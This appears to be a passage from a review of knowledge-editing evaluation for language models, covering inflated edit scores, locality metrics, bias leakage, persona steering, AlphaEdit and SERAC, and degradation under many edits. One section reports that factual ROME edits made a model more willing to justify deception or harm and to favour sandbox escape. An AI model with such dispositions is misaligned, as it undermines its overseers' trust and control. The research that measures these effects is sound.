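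In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much conventional scoring overstates an edit's success. They tested six editing methods on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using ZsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. Conventional scoring used teacher forcing, cut off the output at the length of the reference answer and gave credit for partial matches. For the realistic score, the model received instructions with the question and wrote until it stopped, and another language model judged the whole answer.

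Average edit success fell from about 96% under conventional scoring to 38.9% on QAEdit, 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the QAEdit average for Llama-2-7b-chat. Success also fell sharply on the two older datasets, so harder questions cannot be the main reason for the drop. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on QAEdit, and GRACE fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. Models edited with GRACE often gave the right answer and then continued with false information, which the conventional test had cut off.

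These figures measure only whether edits worked, so they don't show whether other answers changed too. Yang and colleagues found consistently favourable locality after single edits, but they tested it with questions on subjects far from the edit. In their example, an edit about photographer Grete Stern's husband is paired with a question about when a clock tower in London was built.

Teacher forcing can inflate locality scores for the same reason. When Liu, Xu and colleagues applied it to the unedited Llama model, the model correctly predicted 40.6% of answer tokens on questions where its own reply agreed with the dataset, and 37.6% where it didn't. The difference is only three points, so an edit could destroy much of the model's knowledge without lowering the score much. The model can often guess the rest of a phrase, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". Requiring every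 token to match doesn't solve the problem, because the model then passed only 0.5% of the questions on which it agreed with the dataset.

Opinions make this problem worse, because one word can reverse a position. Suppose the reference answer is "Harris supports higher taxes on the wealthy" and each of its seven words is one token. If the model now predicts "opposes", the software marks that token wrong and replaces it with "supports" before the model predicts the next word. If the model gets the other six words right, it scores 86% despite reversing her position. ConvSent and PersonalityEdit also score prewritten text, whereas FOE's consistency score is based on what the model writes.

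### Changes that leave the top answer alone

Suppose a model gives "supports" a probability of 90% and "opposes" 10%, and an edit on another topic changes these to 55% and 45%. A test that compares only the top answer would miss the change, because the top answer is still "supports". But chatbots usually sample words according to their probabilities, so the share of users who see "opposes" would rise from 10% to 45%.

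To detect such shifts, the 2026 paper that introduced the editing method GEdit measures the change in probability:

$$
\mathrm{CP} = P_{\text{original}}(o \mid x) - P_{\text{edited}}(o \mid x)
$$

Here $x$ is a locality question and $o$ is its correct answer. The GEdit researchers made 10,000 separate factual edits with each method, restoring the model after every one. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

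| Method | Locality questions answered correctly (%) | Average loss of probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.2 | 5.3 |
| MEMIT | 21.6 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 21.7 | 3.0 |
| GEdit | 21.6 | 1.0 |

The ordinary locality scores differ by half a point, while ROME's loss of probability is five times GEdit's. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J show the same pattern. The correct answer is the model's top choice on only about a fifth of the questions, so its average probability was probably low to begin with, and a loss of 5.3 points is large by comparison.

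CP keeps the sign of each change, so a method that causes large gains on some questions and large losses on others could average close to zero. Like CounterMoral's measure, it also can't detect much when the answer was improbable before the edit.

Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest testing locality metrics by checking whether they improve when an edit protects old outputs more strongly, for instance through a higher $\lambda$ in MEMIT. They found that conventional metrics tracked the strength of protection only weakly, while measures that compare the model's predictions before and after the edit tracked it much better. They take these predictions at the end of the question, so the measures cover only the start of the answer.

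### What longer answers reveal

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Quintin Pope and colleagues looked for changes in longer answers without choosing in advance which changes to test for. They used ROME to make ten edits in a row to Llama-3-8B, a base model without chat training. All the edits concerned facts. One changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, another changed Mohammad Naseem's country of residence when he died to Tajikistan, and a third changed the year the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service. Others concerned parents, universities and dates of death.

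They then gave both models statements from 135 persona categories, such as agreeableness, political views and desire for power, and asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each model wrote a short free-form reply. For each category, GPT-5 read 20 replies from each model and proposed a hypothesis about how they differed.

A second language model tested each hypothesis blind on 200 new replies. It received one reply at a time, with its prompt, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the reply fitted the hypothesis's description of one model rather than the other. Pope and colleagues counted a hypothesis as confirmed if these ratings separated the models better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. They also used the prompt sets BOLD, which consists of openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

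| Prompts | Hypotheses | Confirmed, average of three runs | Average AUC of confirmed hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona statements | 135 | 41 | 0.626 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37 | 0.709 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.705 |

AUC is the probability that the judge ranks a random pair of replies, one from each model, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.626 means about 63 correct pairs in 100. The difference is modest, and the average is biased upward because it covers only the hypotheses that passed. Results on the conventional persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

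The edited model often brought up politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. On some BOLD prompts, it described entertainers as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims. It also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales. On some persona prompts, it was more likely to justify deception or harm and to favour pursuing large goals at any cost.

The evidence for a change in values is weaker than the evidence for a change in style. The hypothesis about neuroticism, which described a shift from personal stories to clinical language, reached an AUC of 0.729. The AUC was 0.583 for a category about dropping honesty or harmlessness to achieve good outcomes and 0.584 for one about escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment), both near the lowest values that passed. Many hypotheses also combine several differences, so a judge could recognise the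 edited model by its religious or clinical language without detecting any greater tolerance of deception. Pope and colleagues caution that a confirmed hypothesis may not be accurate in every clause, and they did not test the summary themes separately.

The number of confirmed differences also depends on the judge. A separate run on the persona prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, confirmed only 9 of 135 hypotheses. Gemini and GPT-5-nano each confirmed about half as many as the main judge, averaged over all three sets of prompts.

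General damage could explain some of the changes. After the edits, the model's output was more often repetitive, contradictory or off topic, and its accuracy on neighbouring facts averaged 80.3%. Ten consecutive edits are also about as many as ROME handled well on GPT-J. Pope and colleagues did not run a test of general ability, which would have shown how badly the edits damaged the model.

General damage is a poor explanation for the political drift, however. Damage alone wouldn't obviously make a model turn to Albania in particular, but Tirana, Albania's capital, was one of the inserted answers. This looks like the leakage after the Louvre edit, where inserting "Rome" also made "Vatican" more likely. The greater readiness to justify harm has no such link to the edits, and a less coherent model might endorse harmful statements because it follows the question less well. A useful control would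 be ten edits whose answers are unrelated to Eastern Europe or Central Asia. If the turn to Albania disappeared but the tolerance of harm remained, general damage or something common to ROME edits would be the likelier cause of that tolerance.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average locality score counts every unwanted change equally and does not show whom it affects. If accuracy drops by 20 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the test and stays the same for everyone else, the average drops by only two points.

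Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, broke down the results of model edits by race, region and gender. Their benchmark, SEESAW-CF, has 3,516 edits to a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, birthplace or native language. They tested constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT on GPT-J, and MEMIT on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, but did not test ROME.

One set of questions is about other people for whom the inserted answer is already true. After an edit changes one man's native language from Dutch to English, the test checks whether the model still prefers English to Dutch for Barack Obama. If the edit only made "English" more likely everywhere, the model would prefer English more strongly for Obama, so a loss of confidence suggests that the edit disturbed the model in some other way. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can't detect this loss because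 they use people who share the old answer.

When MEND changed a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black citizens of African countries and East Asian citizens of Asian countries. Its confidence about citizens of North American countries was less affected. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had more training data about North Americans and so represented them more robustly. But the pattern varies with the method and the model. Fine-tuning particularly damaged answers about North Americans and Europeans. With MEMIT, three of the five models lost more confidence about men than about women.

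Other questions test different facts about the edited person. One test changes the gender of the physicist Lee DuBridge to female and then checks the model's answer about DuBridge's field of work. That field is documented, so any change in the answer is leakage. Across several models, edits to gender, citizenship or birthplace reduced confidence in unrelated facts such as field of work.

They also had the edited models write freely about the people concerned, and checked the text for bias using automatic and human ratings. Edits to gender and citizenship led to more sexist and xenophobic text. Unlike Pope and colleagues, they chose which biases to look for in advance, which makes the result easier to interpret but leaves out any they didn't think of. In both studies, though, purely factual edits changed text that expresses attitudes.

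### How much an unedited model varies

A model's stated opinions can vary with the prompt even if nobody edits the model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of propositions to agree or disagree with. The models answered differently when they had to choose an option than when they could reply freely. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and on the wording of the proposition.

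A single reply before the edit and another after it therefore reveal little about leakage. Suppose a model favours a tax in a share $p$ of its replies before an edit and $q$ after it. The probability that two such replies disagree is

$$
p(1-q) + q(1-p)
$$

Suppose a model supports a position in 70% of its replies, and an edit to a different opinion leaves that rate unchanged. A reply sampled before the edit and one sampled after it will still disagree 42% of the time, so a test that counts matching answers would report 58% locality for a model with no leakage. If the edit instead lowers the rate to 50%, the model has moved from clear support to an even split, but the locality score falls only to 50%.

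Repeated sampling solves this problem. The tester asks the unedited model the same question many times, in two batches, and the difference between the batches shows how much the answers vary by chance. The tester then samples the edited model in the same way and checks whether its answers differ from the unedited model's by more than that. With 20 replies from each model, the standard error of the difference between 0.7 and 0.5 is about 0.15, so the change could easily be chance. With 100 replies from each, it is about 0.07, and a change of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance.

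The tester should also use several wordings and keep them the same before and after the edit. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and show how many of 100 replies favour the tax.

| Wording | Unedited, first batch | Unedited, second batch | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the rich pay more tax? | 72 | 69 | 58 |
| Is it fair to raise taxes on high earners? | 55 | 58 | 43 |
| Agree or disagree: the wealthy should pay more. | 88 | 86 | 77 |

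The unedited batches differ by at most three replies, while support after the edit is lower for every wording, by 12 points on average. This drop is nearly four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a tester who used the first wording before the edit and the third after it would see support rise from 72 to 77.

Testers can also judge how much a change matters by comparing it with the variation across wordings. In this example, the leakage is real but smaller than the effect of rewording the question, which alone moves the unedited model's support by about 30 points. If the tester always takes the model's most probable answer, repeated sampling shows no variation, and small changes in wording are the only way to find out how settled the opinion was.

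For longer answers, the equivalent baseline is to run the whole blind comparison on two batches of replies from the unedited model and count the differences the judge confirms. Pope and colleagues don't report such a run. Their closest test used a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The same procedure confirmed none of 135 persona hypotheses there, even with 400 judgments per hypothesis instead of 200. That makes it unlikely that most of the 41 differences after the ROME edits were false alarms, although the two tests used different models.

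## Whether opinions can be separated inside a model

An edit to one opinion can change another for two reasons. It may take effect on questions it was not meant for, or the change it makes inside the model may affect several answers at once. The leakage formula separates the two. Let $u_g$ be a direction (a vector of length one) in the edited layer's output along which the model's answer to some other question $g$ varies. The edit moves the output for a key $k$ along $u_g$ by

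$$
a(k)\cdot (v_* - W k_*)^{T} u_g
$$

The first factor is the share of the edit that reaches the key, which depends partly on the editing method. The second is the overlap between the requested change and the other opinion. If a model represents two opinions along nearly the same direction, an editor can hardly change one without changing the other. Questions about Harris's different positions share a key, so the first factor is 1 for all of them. Editing one position can therefore leave the others unchanged only if the second factor is small or later layers filter out the change.

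### Steering along one direction and measuring others

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured overlaps of this kind in eight chat models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They built 33 directions, which they call semantic axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. For each axis they chose ten pairs of opposite words, put each word into five short prompts, and recorded the model's internal vector at the end of each prompt. The axis is the average difference between the vectors for the two words in a pair. The alignment of two axes is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposed.

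They repeated this with no system prompt and with prompts asking for a helpful assistant, a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican. Across 9,493 common words, closeness to "liberal" had almost no correlation with closeness to "good" with no system prompt (0.02). Under the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.75. Under the conservative persona it reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

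They then steered the model along one axis while it rated words on another. For example, they pushed its internal vector along soft–hard while it chose whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". The push was a third as long as the vector, and they applied it at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model's layers. The spillover is the change this causes in the log-odds of the two answers, averaged over 1,000 words. The 33 axes give 33 × 32 = 1,056 combinations of a steered axis and a different rated axis.

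The table gives the correlation between alignment and spillover, depending on which persona's alignments they used to predict it.

| Alignments taken from | Spillover under the liberal persona | Spillover under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Where the two personas' alignments differed, their spillovers tended to differ in the same direction (a correlation of 0.69).

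Part of this correlation is built into the method. If $x$ is the internal vector and the push along axis $f$ has length $0.33\|x\|$, then $x$ moves along axis $g$ by

$$
0.33\,\|x\|\cos(f,g)
$$

This is true of any vectors, whatever the model has learned. The experiment tests whether the remaining layers turn that movement into a different answer, and to a fair extent they do. Alignment explains about 35% of the variance in spillover for the liberal persona and 55% for the conservative one. The 1,056 pairs are far from independent observations, because they all come from the same 33 axes.

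The comparison between personas is more informative because it shows that one sentence in the system prompt changes which concepts move together. The differences between the personas were similar in all eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between two much simpler word models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones (0.64 on average). This suggests that the associations come from how partisans write rather than from an editing method.

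None of the axes is a policy opinion, so the steering experiment can't show whether a view on taxes overlaps with a view on abortion. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers to read moral approval from the model's internal vectors, using uncontroversial actions and no persona. They then applied the classifiers to actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For the actions they expected conservatives to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the classifier. A persona evidently changes many moral judgments together. An edit to one opinion could therefore change the others if it also pushed the model toward a partisan persona.

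An edit may or may not do the same, because steering differs from editing weights. Steering adds a vector at a chosen token whatever the question is, so the first factor in the formula does not apply. A ROME edit takes effect only to the extent that a key resembles the subject key, and it acts at the subject's name in a lower layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona-specific pattern appeared only about halfway up the layers. The alignments in the table therefore describe what could happen to an edit's effect in later layers, and they may be a poor guide to the directions in the edited layer.

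### Left and right are more than one direction

Hu, Yang and colleagues use four political axes in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), instead of the single left-right direction that researchers often look for in a model. They argue that a single axis merges opinions that a model may represent separately.

| Dimension | Left-leaning concept | Right-leaning concept |
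|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They wrote about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and used them to learn a direction for each concept in eight open-weight models of up to eight billion weights. In Llama3-8B, the directions for one left-leaning and one right-leaning concept had a correlation of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28. The text identifies the pair as equality and authority, but the figure caption lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition, so it is unclear which left-leaning concept they mean.

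Hu and colleagues used the same method in both layers, so the separation of the concepts in the deeper layer must come from the model, although they attribute it to their method. The depth at which the concepts separate matters for editing because Cao and colleagues made their ROME edits in the fifth layer of a similar Llama model. If a left-wing and a right-wing concept still share a direction at that depth, an edit meant to move one could also move the other.

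The 0.85 correlation may instead come from the technique used to find the directions. That technique, RepE, takes the direction in which the statements' vectors vary most, without using the left and right labels. In early layers, left-leaning and right-leaning statements nearly overlap, so this direction may reflect topic or wording rather than politics. If so, the high correlation would not show that the model had confused equality with authority.

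Tests on new data give stronger evidence against a single axis. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on their own statements and tested them on questions from two online political quizzes. Classifiers for the separate dimensions stayed accurate, while one trained only on left and right did worse. A model's economic and civil views are therefore at least partly separable by a classifier.

Researchers who can read two opinions separately may still be unable to change one without affecting the other. Hu and colleagues also steered Mistral-7B along the economic direction, which moved its view of inherited wealth between doubtful and enthusiastic depending on which way and how strongly they pushed. Their printed examples follow economic steering with economic questions, whereas measuring leakage would require asking about policing or censorship. One result suggests that such a test should look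 inside the model as well as at its answers. When they steered the model against taxing the rich, its most likely next words turned negative in the late layers, but the last two layers replaced them with the beginning of "subjective", so a user would see a polite refusal to take sides even though the opinion inside had changed.

### Projecting the edit away from protected keys

If a model can represent two opinions separately, an editor might keep an edit to one from changing the other by controlling which keys the edit affects. *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) proposes doing this by restricting the update to directions that protected keys do not use.

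Let the columns of $K_0$ be the protected keys. An update $\Delta$ leaves their outputs unchanged if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To find such updates, AlphaEdit decomposes the matrix $K_0K_0^{T}$ into eigenvectors and collects those with eigenvalue zero in a matrix $U_0$. If $u$ is one of them, then

$$
0 = u^{T}K_0K_0^{T}u = \|K_0^{T}u\|^2
$$

so $u$ is at right angles to every protected key. The projection $P = U_0U_0^{T}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along these directions and removes the rest. Hence $PK_0 = 0$, and any update of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ does nothing to the protected keys. AlphaEdit then chooses the best update of this form:

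$$
\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2
$$

The first term makes the new edits succeed. The second discourages changes to $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. For a single first edit, the solution reduces to

$$
\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{T}P}{k_*^{T}Pk_* + \lambda}
$$

This has the same form as ROME's update, so we can again calculate each key's share of the edit. Suppose keys have three components, the subject key is $(1,1,0)$, the only protected key is $(1,0,0)$, and $\lambda$ is negligible. The table compares AlphaEdit with a ROME update that has no projection and treats all directions alike.

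| Key | What it stands for | Share without projection | Share with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | The protected key | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | An unlisted key that overlaps only in the protected direction | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | An unlisted key that overlaps in another direction | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | The same politician, another issue | 1 | 1 |

The projection protects some unlisted keys but doubles the leakage to others. The edit must still produce its full effect on the subject key, so it has to act more strongly along the directions that remain.

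The last row shows the limit for opinions. When Harris's name comes before the issue, all her positions have the same key at her name. If the editor protects that key, then $Pk_* = 0$ and the edit does nothing; otherwise, the edit affects all her positions in full. No choice of $P$ can separate them. Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the subject and the relation together, which would make protection possible, but Park and colleagues describe it as encoding only the subject, which is correct for a question that starts with the name. Editing at a later token, as RETS does, would give the positions different keys that could be protected separately, though it shifts the risk toward other politicians' views on the same issue.

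Several edits to one politician create a further problem, because the second term in the objective treats the earlier edits as something to preserve. Suppose an editor changes Harris's positions one at a time, always with the same key, and let $q = k_*^{T}Pk_*$. In one layer, the $n$th edit moves the output only this fraction of the way to its target:

$$
\frac{q}{nq+\lambda} \approx \frac{1}{n}
$$

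The second edit moves the output half of the way toward its own value vector, and the tenth moves it a tenth of the way. After ten edits, the output is roughly the average of all ten value vectors. MEMIT also produces roughly an average when it makes several edits with the same key in a single batch. AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits therefore makes it harder to rewrite a politician's whole record.

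The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the algebra. AlphaEdit estimates the protected keys from 100,000 factual triples drawn from Wikipedia. A key in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 components, so that many varied keys would normally leave no direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore counts very small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled keys. Other keys have no guarantee, and a sample of encyclopaedic facts may include few keys from conversations in which a chatbot explains its opinions.

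Park and colleagues measured what proportion of an update's effect on neighbouring subjects in LLaMA3 came from components common to many names rather than specific to one. It was 0.81 for AlphaEdit, 0.68 for MEMIT and 0.02 for their own method, SUIT. AlphaEdit's projection away from the sample had evidently not removed the components that names share.

Neither FOE nor CounterMoral tests AlphaEdit. Its results on facts give little reason to expect it to protect a politician's other positions, since on RippleEdits it still changed many other answers about an edited subject.

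### Deciding question by question

SERAC avoids the shared key. Its scope classifier compares the text of each question with the stored edits, so it can treat two questions about Harris differently even if they begin with the same words.

Mitchell and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. The slower one reads the edit and the question together. The faster one, which they mainly used, turns each into a vector and takes the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability that the question is in scope:

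$$
g(z, x) = e^{-\|E(z) - E(x)\|^2}
$$

Here $z$ is the edit, $x$ is the question and $E$ is the network that produces the vectors. The edit applies if $g$ is at least one half, which means the distance is at most $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 0.83. The edit scope is therefore a ball around the edit. Training moves in-scope questions into the ball and out-of-scope questions out of it.

To handle the Harris edit, the classifier would have to treat "Does Harris agree with a senator who wants the tax?" as within the edit's scope and "What is Harris's opinion on LGBTQ+ rights?" as outside it, even though the second question is worded more like the edited one. It could learn this from enough examples. For factual edits, Mitchell and colleagues generated hard examples automatically, by turning an edit into a true-or-false question or by finding unrelated questions with similar wording. For opinions,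 someone would have to decide whether a question about the inheritance tax is in scope before the classifier could learn it.

Even with good examples, SERAC would suit opinions badly in some respects. The classifier gives a probability that the edit applies, but the decision is all or nothing. If the edit should make Harris's opposition to the inheritance tax somewhat more likely, SERAC can only keep the old answer or pass the question to the second model. It also retrieves only the most relevant edit, so a question about Harris's economic views in general would use one of her edited positions and leave out the others. The classifier also bases its decision on the user's request, which may not mention an opinion that appears in the answer. For example, a speech in Harris's style may mention the tax even if the user didn't.

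SERAC had the best results on ConvSent and left neighbouring judgments unchanged in CounterMoral. But the out-of-scope questions in those tests concern other topics or actions, so neither test shows whether SERAC's classifier can distinguish between two positions held by the same person.

### When one change of opinion takes many edits

Weight edits do more damage as they accumulate, and changing an opinion thoroughly may take many of them. FOE lists up to 15 positions for a single politician. ROME edits to moral judgments rarely carry over when the action is reworded. Editing all ten of CounterMoral's rewordings for each of 300 actions would take 3,000 edits for one ethical theory.

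In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made factual edits one after another and tested the models' general abilities along the way. The table gives Llama2-7B's percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. PMET is an editing method related to MEMIT.

| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
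| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

After 50 ROME edits, the model did hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and after 100 it no longer produced usable answers. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect, because heavily edited models reply to everything with an empty string or random characters.

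The good scores of PMET and MEND don't mean that they are safe. Mistral-7B's general ability fell to zero after only 20 edits with PMET. Li and colleagues tested general ability, not whether the edits held, and a method that changes very little will easily preserve ability. When Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with MEND to each of three other models, almost none of the edits worked and general ability fell to zero.

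AlphaEdit lasts much longer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with 2,000 factual edits and continued to 10,000. In the next table, efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is more likely than the old one, and the last column is the neighbourhood score, also a percentage.

| Model | Edits | Efficacy | Neighbourhood score |
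|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J | 0 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

After 2,000 edits, the edits still worked, but Llama3-8B had lost 20 points on neighbouring subjects, which the projection was supposed to protect. The results at 5,000 edits are harder to believe. Another 5,000 edits would be unlikely to restore a model that had truly collapsed, yet GPT-J returned to 97.8%, and its scores on general language tasks showed no collapse in between. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

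The decline in Llama3-8B's general abilities is more gradual and more believable. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after 10,000 edits, with most of the loss coming after the first 5,000. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. All the edits concerned facts, so the XSTest drop is another case of factual edits changing how a model handles questions of conduct. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer designs, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where its efficacy was below 50% after 2,000 edits.

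Editing facts one at a time can also change more neighbouring answers than editing them in batches. When Park and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to LLaMA3 with AlphaEdit, 31.0% of neighbouring answers survived when they edited in batches of 100, but 16.5% survived when they edited one fact at a time. With SUIT, the share fell by only about two points. Someone who updates politicians' positions as they change would be editing one at a time.

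The most worrying result for opinions may be that, after 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan's models often wrote incoherent text even though their probability-based scores matched the original paper's. Correcting a fault they found in the published code for generating text fixed the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not explain the remaining incoherence. A model can pass a factual test by giving one word a higher probability than another, but it has to write several coherent sentences to give an opinion with reasons.
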